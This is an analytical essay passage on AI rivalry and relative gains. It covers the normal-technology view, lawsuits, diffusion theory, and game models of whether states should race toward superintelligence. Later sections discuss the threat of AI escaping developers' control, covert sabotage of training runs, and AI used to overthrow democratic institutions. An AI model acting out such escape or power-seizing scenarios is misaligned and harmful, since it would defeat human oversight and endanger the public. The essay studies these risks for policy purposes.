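It is unclear how much of an advantage carries over in practice, and the answer probably differs between kinds of contest. Pilz and colleagues suggested that a company could entrench itself after losing its technical lead, for example by building its chatbot into a search engine and office software that people already use. Against arguments of this kind, an essay in Lawfare argues that AI products show few of the network effects that would keep a first mover dominant. If so, entrenchment is weaker in the market for AI than it was for social networks, where people joined because their friends had. But this argument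 is about products, and doesn't settle whether an election winner can change the voting rules or a victorious army can keep what it has taken.

### What published critics have and have not argued

Another critique of the normal-technology view, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), also brings in rivalry, but uses it to argue that AI is dangerous and unlike earlier technologies. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right that institutions adopt AI slowly, but replies that this tells us about institutions, not AI. It argues that competition gives AI companies a reason to keep building models that make errors, and that the United States and its allies should keep control of the technology while their adversaries improve their offensive capabilities. It doesn't argue that one side could win a contest with a small lead while most of society adopted AI slowly.

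Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports the argument that if AI begins to improve itself, the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting economic and global power advantage. This argument is explicitly about relative position, but it depends on self-improving AI producing a very large lead. Alexander and colleagues say their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over whether AI will soon improve itself to the point of superintelligence.

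These critics mostly dispute how capable AI will become, a question the relative-gains objection can leave open. Someone could accept that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, that most organisations will need decades to adapt to it, and that no country will use it to dominate the world, and still think a slightly better model could win a close election or a battle next year. Forecasts of slow economy-wide growth would not refute this view. The better test is whether armies, campaigns and trading firms are as slow to make good use of AI as hospitals and courts.

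## The normal-technology view and what it says about rivalry

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of the claim that AI will change most institutions slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet were normal. Those technologies transformed societies, but over decades, and people stayed in charge of them. The essay mostly covers how fast AI will affect society as a whole and how much harm it could do. It has much less on who would gain at whose expense, so critics could object that the normal-technology view overlooks relative gains.

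### Why the effects should be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four activities. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the social process through which adoption spreads. An invention can appear suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, because people have to find out what works and reorganise around it.

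Safety explains part of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and most of these relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis.

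Organisations also have to change how they work. Electric power did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning had to be safe enough for real roads. Many people who adopt a tool barely use it. The 2025 essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The share is probably higher now, but the distinction between trying a tool and relying on it still matters.

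In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor summarized their thesis as the claim that a long chain of events connects a more capable model to its effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Many limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, such as the time a clinical trial takes, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

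The position has not changed much as AI has advanced. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will do more to set the pace. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. They put themselves high on both axes, neither of which measures who gains relative to whom.

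The normal-technology view still allows for AI to produce winners. In Thompson's summary, it is normal for a new technology to create monopolies and winner-take-all markets. But most of the evidence for slow diffusion concerns averages across an economy or a profession. Two election campaigns with a few thousand staff each could use AI for every task without visibly changing the national share of work hours that involve AI.

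Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer. They argue that much knowledge within organisations is unwritten and that each organisation may have to learn separately how to use AI. Even a campaign in a hurry can't skip that step. But this delay also creates relative gains, because when organisations learn slowly and at different rates, those that learn early gain an edge and can keep it for longer.

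### Two meanings of power

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to discuss power rather than intelligence, and define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their tools let them alter the whole planet. In this sense, everyone's power can grow together. If two towns on a river both get better pumps, each gains power over floods without taking any from the other.

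Political scientists usually mean something else. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl measured this as a difference between two probabilities:

$$M = p_1 - p_2$$

Here p₁ is the chance that B does what A wants if A acts, and p₂ is the chance that B does it anyway. Suppose a government wants its neighbour to drop a tariff. The neighbour would do so with probability 0.4 under threat of sanctions and 0.1 without the threat, so the government's power over it in this matter is 0.3. If the neighbour finds other suppliers and p₁ falls to 0.2, the government's power falls to 0.1. The government has the same resources as before, but it has lost power because its neighbour can resist better.

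The two definitions overlap somewhat. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker, 1964) compares Dahl's definition with others, including one that defines power as the ability to restrict the range of outcomes. Rivals are also part of an actor's environment, so modifying the environment can mean defeating them. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, apply their definition to humanity as a whole. This suits their question of whether people could lose control to AI, but a total for humanity doesn't show when one group gains power over another. If AI doubled a government's ability to suppress protest and did nothing for the protesters, humanity's total power might still appear to have increased.

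The charge is therefore a fair criticism of how the essay frames power, but it doesn't show that any particular claim in the essay is false. The same authors elsewhere discuss people using AI against each other at some length.

### Chess and irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that games mislead people about how far AI can outperform humans. Chess programs are so strong that a person working with one can hardly do better than accept its moves. They attribute this to speed, because chess rewards long, fast calculation and most real tasks do not. In many other areas, they argue, chance causes some error that nobody can remove, which they call irreducible error, and trained people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will do little better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Evidence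 from elections can partly test this prediction.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no side can get very far ahead in these areas. This limit would work like the performance ceilings in the previous section, which stop a richer developer from gaining more. But they compare AI with people, or with people who use AI. In a contest, both sides may use AI, and a difference between them can affect the outcome even if chance has a much larger effect.

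Suppose two investment firms forecast the same prices. Events that neither could have foreseen add 90 to the average squared error of each firm's forecasts. The better firm's own mistakes add 5 and its rival's add 10, so the better firm's total is only 5 percent lower, at 95 against 100. If the errors are normally distributed and the firms' own mistakes are independent, the better firm's forecast is closer to the truth about 52 percent of the time. Without the unforeseeable events, it would be closer about 61 percent of the time, so chance removes most of its advantage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

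Over 1,000 independent forecasts, though, the better firm has about a 90 percent chance of making the more accurate forecast more often than its rival. Irreducible error protects the weaker side in a single contest, but much less in one repeated every day. A party that fights a national election every few years would gain far less from this edge than a trading firm would.

### Races as a safety problem

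Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of the 2025 essay because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics that need deeper study. This is a reasonable limit for one essay, but it excludes the contests realists start with, so the essay can't support a claim that AI won't decide wars.

"AI as Normal Technology" defines a nonmilitary AI arms race as a situation in which companies or governments deploy increasingly powerful AI without adequate oversight. It warns that careless competitors may drive out careful ones. This has happened many times, including in garment factories, meatpacking, mining and steamboats. Firms could cut corners because workers and customers bore much of the cost of accidents. The race to the bottom ended once regulation made firms bear that cost.

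Self-driving cars are their main AI example. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence in California after an accident and later shut down. Waymo, the most cautious of the three, came out ahead. Social media is their counterexample. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product.

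This account describes how a race affects everyone else, but leaves open who wins and what the winner can do afterwards. Even if regulation stops steamboat owners from overloading their boilers, a faster boat that meets the standard will still take customers from a slower one. Waymo's success is also a relative gain, due partly to better safety and partly to Cruise's removal from the road.

Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of countries has the same limit. A country that regulates AI badly will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself, so they see no straightforward reason for countries to race towards lower standards. They compare AI applications to nuclear power, which never produced an arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons, which did. The comparison works well for accidents, but a government that doesn't want to lower its safety standards can still want its industry to be ahead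 of a rival's.

"AI as Normal Technology" considers one case in which a government in a great-power conflict might accept more accidents at home so that its AI industry wins globally. As of April 2025, the paper found no sign of this, and it noted that talk of a race between the United States and China was mostly about developing models, not about careless adoption. Competition over models matters less than it appears if a country's power comes from adopting AI, a theory the paper takes from Jeffrey Ding.

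### Attackers, defenders and a lead of a few months

The charge is weakest on misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) replies to Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. It separates two arguments that readers had often merged. Kapoor and Narayanan expect jobs to change gradually because AI diffuses slowly, but they don't rely on slow diffusion to argue that society can cope with misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything.

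This concession is close to the premise about private use in the previous section. For misuse, the normal-technology view relies instead on the offence-defence balance, which is a question of relative gains because it concerns whether attackers or defenders benefit more from a given capability. If a new tool finds software flaws twice as fast for everyone, a hospital's security depends much less on that absolute gain than on whether its staff can fix the flaws before somebody exploits them.

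Kapoor and Narayanan's favourite precedent is automated bug-finding. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have for years been better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems and money to fund the work. The transition was still rough, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

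However, the offence-defence balance compares attackers with defenders, and rival states are usually both, since each defends its own networks and attacks those of others. If two rivals both have a new tool that favours defence, both become safer. If only one has it, that state can attack with less fear of retaliation, so the tool may still shift power between them.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend spreading AI widely to guard against unequal access. They list concentration of power among AI's systemic risks, along with mass surveillance and democratic backsliding, and argue that such risks become more important than catastrophic ones if AI is normal technology. Their remedies include competition, open models and resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm. They oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because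 this would concentrate power further. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still expected highly capable models to remain widely available.

This policy concerns relative gains, though they don't describe it that way. Like the open sharing of AI that Bostrom considered, it would make private advantages in capability rarer but leave differences in money, data and skill in place.

The policy doesn't remove the lead of whoever has the newest model. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions gain little time because publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier. A few months may matter little for preventing misuse over many years, but they matter in a contest with a fixed date.

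They also value short leads when defenders hold them. They write that testing models before release could help by giving defenders more time to prepare, and they call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. In that programme, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could secure their software. If a head start of a few months is worth giving to a software company so it can fix its code, it's presumably worth something to an army or a political party too.

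### What happens when both sides get better lawyers

The contest that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in most detail is the lawsuit. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that even very capable AI will not, by default, reduce what clients pay to get the results they want. They name three bottlenecks: rules about who may practise law, the adversarial structure of the legal system, and the time judges and clients need to understand the material they are given.

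The argument about adversaries depends on distinguishing the outputs lawyers produce, such as motions, briefs and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as a favourable settlement. AI can make every output cheaper without making the outcome cheaper, because the result of a lawsuit depends largely on which side has better lawyers. If both sides can write twice as many motions for the same money, both may have to do so just to keep their position.

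Settlement talks have the same structure as the bargaining between states in the first section, with a trial in place of a war. Suppose a plaintiff has a 50 percent chance of winning $1 million, so the claim is worth $500,000 before legal costs. A trial would cost each side $200,000, whoever wins. The plaintiff should accept anything over $300,000, and the defendant should pay anything under $700,000. The table assumes they settle in the middle.

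| Use of AI | Plaintiff's trial cost | Defendant's trial cost | Range for a deal | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $200,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 to $700,000 | $500,000 |
| Only the defendant halves its cost | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 to $600,000 | $450,000 |
| Both sides halve their costs | $100,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 to $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Both spend the savings on more work | $200,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 to $700,000 | $500,000 |

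Being the only side with the tool is worth $50,000 to the defendant, even though the merits of the case have not changed. When both sides have it, the settlement returns to its original amount. Both would still save money if the case went to trial, unless they spent the savings on producing more work. The defendant could also get the $450,000 settlement by raising the plaintiff's cost to $300,000, so AI that floods an opponent with paperwork can be as useful as AI that saves its owner work.

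Lawyers have done this before in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. One side can demand far more than it needs, and the other can hand over far more than anyone could read. In one case, a side printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them almost illegible and nauseate the opposing lawyers. Digital search should have made discovery cheaper, but digital storage meant there was much more to search.

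Curl and colleagues cite figures that suggest discovery stayed expensive. It accounts for about a third to a half of litigation costs in cases that use it. One trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced over a thousand pages for every page shown at trial. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in cases with over $250,000 in legal fees rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008.

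The argument is stronger than the figures used to support it. American consumer prices rose by about 25 percent between 2000 and 2008, so the real increase was closer to 40 percent than to a doubling. Companies may also have faced more lawsuits, or larger ones. The figures cover only very large companies and stop in 2008, and nobody knows what discovery would have cost without digital documents. Curl and colleagues accept that the evidence can't establish what digitisation caused. It does show that big lawsuits remained expensive even though searching documents became cheaper.

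Contracts are a more ambiguous example. Between 1996 and 2016, merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages. Lawyers may have been trying to outmanoeuvre each other, but the legal scholar John Coates argues that the extra pages dealt with real new risks. Negotiating a contract can also make both parties better off, which a lawsuit rarely does. Curl and colleagues don't expect this problem in work with no opponent, such as estate planning.

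Some of the reforms they discuss would restrain the contest. Judges can appoint neutral expert witnesses, paid by both parties, instead of relying on experts hired by each side. They can also appoint special masters, outsiders who supervise discovery and stop it from escalating. Parties who freely agree could take their dispute to an AI arbitrator. Congress could pay for more judges, which would be expensive. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold, and calculates that moving all spending on civil legal aid to the federal courts would expand their capacity by at most 30 percent.

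Other reforms would let more people use AI. A company whose chatbot gives specific legal advice risks a lawsuit for practising law without a licence. Arizona and Utah have experimented with looser rules on who may own law firms, and Utah has also experimented with looser rules on who may give legal advice. Arizona had 136 authorised providers in 2025, up from 19 in 2022. Over the same period, Utah tightened its requirements, even though its regulator had received only twenty complaints in total, and its number of providers fell from 39 to 11.

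These access reforms matter because the argument about escalation rests on the assumption that both sides have lawyers. Many people without lawyers could gain a great deal from even mediocre AI. More than 70 percent of defendants in American debt-collection suits lose by default because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form for responding, but one of the options is "laches", a defence based on unreasonable delay that few non-lawyers have heard of. A chatbot that explains the form could help a defendant win a case they would otherwise lose by default. The collector would gain little from its own AI, because it already wins when the defendant doesn't respond.

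However, the collector can also use AI to file more suits. Suppose it files 100, of which 20 have no merit, and no defendant responds. Twenty people lose cases they should have won. If AI helps half of all defendants respond, and the court dismisses the baseless suits against them, only ten people lose wrongly. If AI also lets the collector file 200 suits of the same quality, the number returns to twenty. So the objection is correct that unrepresented people would gain in any given case, but Curl and colleagues may still be right that the system as a whole would not improve.

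The paper makes it hard to claim that Narayanan and Kapoor don't understand relative gains. It also gives their critics a premise, because if the outcome depends on being better than the other side, a client with exclusive access to a better model should win more often or settle on better terms, as in the second row of the table. Curl and colleagues focus on cases where both sides improve, which is probably the usual situation among large law firms that can buy the same software. The relative-gains objection is mainly about the period before the other side has bought it.

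### Diffusion as a source of relative gains

On competition between countries, the 2025 essay relies on the work of Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about how technological revolutions change which country leads the world economy. Ding argues that the advantage goes to the country that most widely and quickly spreads a general-purpose technology, one with uses in most parts of the economy. The more common explanation is that a country rises by dominating the most important new industries. In Ding's account, a country needs more than a small elite of inventors. Above all, it needs a broad base of engineers and technicians who can adapt the technology to ordinary businesses.

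One of Ding's cases is the Japanese challenge that worried American officials during the FSX and HDTV disputes. Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and several other advanced industries, and by the first half of the 1990s Japan's economy was 71 percent as large as America's. On the usual theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy. The United States had trained more people to use them, and its productivity surged in the later 1990s. American officials had focused on the wrong industries, or at least focused on them too much.

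*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on the book, broadly praised Ding's theory but raised several objections. David Kang argued that Japan was never likely to overtake a country with a much larger population, and that its failure to reform its economy explains more than the slow spread of computers does. Japan's economy grew by only about 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding replied that size and efficiency both matter, and that Japan was a serious challenger on a measure that combines them. This answers Kang's point about population better than his point about reform, since a country that resists economic reform may also be slow to computerise.

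Ding's theory is about relative gains, which is what matters most for the charge against the normal-technology view. AI can spread slowly within countries and still produce relative gains between them, because it spreads faster in some than in others. Suppose two countries with equal economies both have access to the same AI. One adopts it widely and grows by 2 percent a year, while the other adopts it more slowly and grows by 1 percent. After 30 years both are better off, but the first economy is about a third larger than the second. The first country can afford a bigger army, more research and more foreign aid, even if the second invented the technology.

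The theory covers only some forms of power. In a 2025 podcast from ECIPE, a European economic think tank, Ding said that the book is about how technology helped Britain become the leader in productivity, and is not meant to explain everything behind Britain's rise as a great power. Wei and Etel Solingen pointed out that some countries that are good at diffusion do not come to dominate others, and asked whether war and geopolitical ambition might drive diffusion instead of following from it.

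The theory also describes a very slow process. The political scientist Daniel Drezner observed that, if Ding is right, shifts of power begin decades before anyone can see them. This makes the theory hard for a politician to use when deciding what to do this year, and nearly useless for predicting a contest that ends this year. For example, a country on course to lead the world economy in 2050 could still lose a battle in 2027 to a rival with better drones.

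### Which parts of the charge hold

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss relative gains in lawsuits, in the balance between attackers and defenders and, drawing on Ding, in the long-run rivalry of nations. In each case they look either at what happens after both sides have adopted AI or at differences that build up over decades. They don't analyse a contest decided in the few months before one side catches up with the other's better model, and they acknowledge that they offer no analysis of war.

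This gap weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's inference that people need not worry so much about the speed of capability development because the effects depend on deployment. It does little damage to the forecast behind that inference, that jobs and productivity will change gradually. In a close contest between two organisations that have already deployed AI, the difference between them may be that one has a faster developer. How much this matters depends on how strongly the contest rewards a small advantage and whether the other side can match it in time.

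## The case that racing for an AI advantage defeats itself

The third position is that an actor can accept that relative gains from AI are real and still be wise not to chase them, because racing for an edge would leave it worse off than mutual restraint. Its rivals may react before it can use the edge, the race may increase a danger that both sides share, and victory may damage the winner's own institutions. Nearly all the published work is about the United States and China, and about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task.

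Katzke and Futerman make all three arguments in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They were responding to calls, endorsed by a congressional commission in 2024, for an American "Manhattan Project" to build advanced AI before China does. They argue from the racers' own premises that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, act rationally and put their own survival first.

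The military premise is demanding. It requires AI to overcome nuclear deterrence and to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Their argument is therefore about bids for dominance and may not apply to smaller advantages.

### Rivals react before anyone can use the edge

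If an American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, a rational Chinese government would not wait for the United States to finish it. Katzke and Futerman think that if China can steal the research, it will keep pace, and the American project will have helped it do so. If it can't, they think it has a reason to attack the data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

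They see only three ways out for the United States. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but a huge project is hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expects to win, but such a close race would leave the United States no spare time for safety.

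In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the same hostile reaction but think it could prevent a race. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state considering a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that expectation should deter it from trying.

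The sabotage could start with spying and move on to covert interference, in which hackers or insiders corrupt a training run. Open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants would come next, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so sabotage could pass for an ordinary failure. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but construction could take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage it.

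Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this kind of deterrence already exists but has to be maintained. They recommend that governments make clear what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. Governments should also allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs a consumer chatbot. They see the standoff as a way to buy time for better verification and don't intend it to last for decades.

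One objection is that a government may be unwilling to carry out the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close to being built. A government might still risk war if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

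It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Corrupting a training run may set the developer back by months, but it leaves the researchers, their methods and probably most of the chips intact. In the long run, better algorithms could let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, leaving no large target to attack. A state would also struggle to decide when to act, because AI development gives no warning as clear as a missile launch. It could end up attacking an ordinary commercial project if it acts early, or acting too late if it waits for proof.

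Covert sabotage could make war more likely. Deterrence works best when each side knows what the other can do, but secret cyberattacks may leave a government unaware that a rival has compromised its systems. *Triple Risk* warns that two states could then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

MAIM offers almost no protection against small advantages. A government won't bomb a data centre because a rival's drones have slightly better targeting software. States that fall slightly behind are more likely to copy what their rival has or buy something similar, and the rival can still benefit if they take too long.

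### A danger that both sides share

The argument about shared danger concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can't stop it. The argument holds even if nobody attacks. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it becomes both more likely and more harmful if the racers' own premise is true. A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. Only very rapid improvement could produce a decisive lead, and that would leave little time to develop new methods of control. A race also gives developers a reason to move staff and computing power out of safety research.

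*Triple Risk* adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety. If several countries decide separately what is safe, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for all. But rivals also have a reason to help each other with safety methods, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, for example, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

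In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad the shared danger must be before restraint serves a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means accepting delay for maximum safety, and one of the two still wins eventually. A safe win is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. This never happens to a winner that paused. After reviewing surveys of AI researchers, Roussel and colleagues set the chance of it happening to a winner that raced at 15 percent.

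When both states make the same choice, the one in front wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

Here Δ is a state's lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. With no lead, each state has an even chance of winning. With Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the leader wins 88 percent of the time. Racing while the rival pauses adds the equivalent of 0.15 to a state's capability, so the weaker state in this example could raise its chance from 12 to 38 percent if it races while the leader pauses.

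The following table applies the model to two equally capable states, with σ = 0.1 and W = 1, so that a safe loss is worth nothing. Each number is one state's expected payoff.

| The state's choice | C = 1, rival pauses | C = 1, rival races | C = 4, rival pauses | C = 4, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.18 |

If C is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and get 0.28, although both would have got 0.50 by pausing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If C is 4, a state does better by racing only if its rival races, so each prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. If C is 10, a state does better by pausing whatever its rival does, though only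 slightly better if the rival races (−1.04 against −1.08).

In general, a state should answer a pause with a pause if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})(1-p) - 1$$

where s is the 0.85 chance that a racing winner keeps control, B is (1 − s)/σ, and p is the state's own chance of winning if both pause. For the two equal states in the table, the threshold is about 1.6. Pausing becomes the better choice regardless of the rival at about 8.9. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the first threshold to about 0.8, and so does doubling the uncertainty to 0.2. States therefore have more reason to hold back when defeat is tolerable or when nobody can be sure that a sprint would succeed.

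An existing lead can make restraint harder to agree on. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and C is 2. The leader will probably win anyway, so it prefers to pause even if the other state races. The other state prefers to race because that triples its chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. Their other three situations are Trust; Preemption, in which both race; and Safe Harmony, in which both pause.

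The model assumes that a pause removes all danger, which strengthens the case for restraint. It also treats C as known, though in practice political leaders have to judge it. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls, international summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But President Trump rescinded that order soon after returning to office in 2025, so the evidence on governments is mixed. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that a ruling party facing an election may make short-term choices that are bad for the country.

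### Winning abroad and losing at home

Katzke and Futerman think the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race and kept control of its AI. A system that could overpower foreign armies could probably overpower domestic opponents too. One company, a project leader or part of the security services might control it, and courts and legislatures would then depend on the controller's goodwill. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe similar coup scenarios. A race would increase the risk because the winner would have to build the system quickly and in secret, without much public oversight.

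A country's relative gain over its rival would also be a relative gain for a few of its citizens over everyone else. This is a strong reply to people who want to race to defend democracy. It is less likely to persuade a ruler who wants more power at home, and it may give that ruler another reason to race.

### A race with no finish line

A separate objection is that no country can win an AI race. In their Lawfare essay *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that competition in AI has no clear end, unlike the space race, which ended with the Moon landing. A country that pulls ahead gets a temporary advantage. To make it permanent, the country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission, which is much more than most people mean by winning a race.

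They also argue that moving faster can help followers. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Followers can also train their own models on a leader's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

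Some technologies leak to rivals much less. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making equipment have lasted for decades, because both depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. They also consider self-improving AI as a possible exception, but doubt that it would produce a lasting lead unless the returns from self-improvement were exponential, since shortages of hardware and electricity would probably slow the leader.

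Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes a similar argument against the claim that governments should drop safety rules to win. That claim holds only if a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, the rules slow development substantially, and the lead adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three premises. Against the first, he cites a ranking of chatbots by user preference, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China.

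Those figures are now old, and some of the convergence they show may reflect the limits of the tests. Abiri also cites a general-knowledge test on which the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, but by then the best models were close to the test's ceiling.

The claim that leads disappear quickly is in tension with *The Manhattan Trap*. A lead of only a few months is unlikely to be decisive, so rivals have less reason to start a war over it, while a lasting lead would be worth winning. Opponents of racing can argue that any lead is either too brief to justify great risks or so valuable that it provokes a dangerous reaction. But some leads are too short for dominating the world and still long enough to decide an election. Arbel and Tokson themselves consider an American lead worth having, but they object that politicians treat it as more important than everything else.

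### The reply from those who would race

Supporters of racing answer that restraint works only if the rival also stops. After prominent researchers called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to build it, backed by over $53 billion in investment. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose an American bid for monopoly, expect a voluntary moratorium to fail. Armies want AI that can hack and operate autonomously, which are the abilities meant to trigger a pause, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

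Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a state might build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States is about to build it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. Given those estimates, it should go ahead. Stopping would be the better choice only if an agreement reduced the chance that China builds it to below 10 percent.

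Katzke and Futerman think inspections could achieve this. Research on arms control suggests that agreements are easiest to check when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and is not widely used in the economy. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions, because it would need enormous, visible data centres. This seems optimistic, since the companies closest to superintelligence also build commercial products, and the same data centres could serve both purposes. They concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites.

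The payoffs determine how reliable the checks must be. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if there is at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. In the Roussel model with two equal states, the required chance is 31 percent if C is 4 and 79 percent if C is 2. Weak inspections are therefore enough only if losing control would be far worse than losing the race.

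The racers' strongest reply may be that the shared danger is small. If racing gave the same speed advantage but carried a 1 percent risk of losing control instead of 15 percent, C would have to be about 38 instead of 1.6 for equal states to prefer answering a pause with a pause. A government that considers loss of control very unlikely can therefore race rationally, even if it agrees that losing control would be terrible. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments might accept even a double-digit risk to avoid defeat. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

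Aschenbrenner argued that racing could improve safety, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its AI safe. *Triple Risk* replies that this assumes the United States could build superintelligence without provoking a war, that China would then accept American terms without unacceptable losses, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. It also questions whether China is racing at all, and attributes much of the talk of a race to Americans. Arbel and Tokson worry that such talk could become self-fulfilling, as each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response.

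### Statements on mutual limits by December 2026

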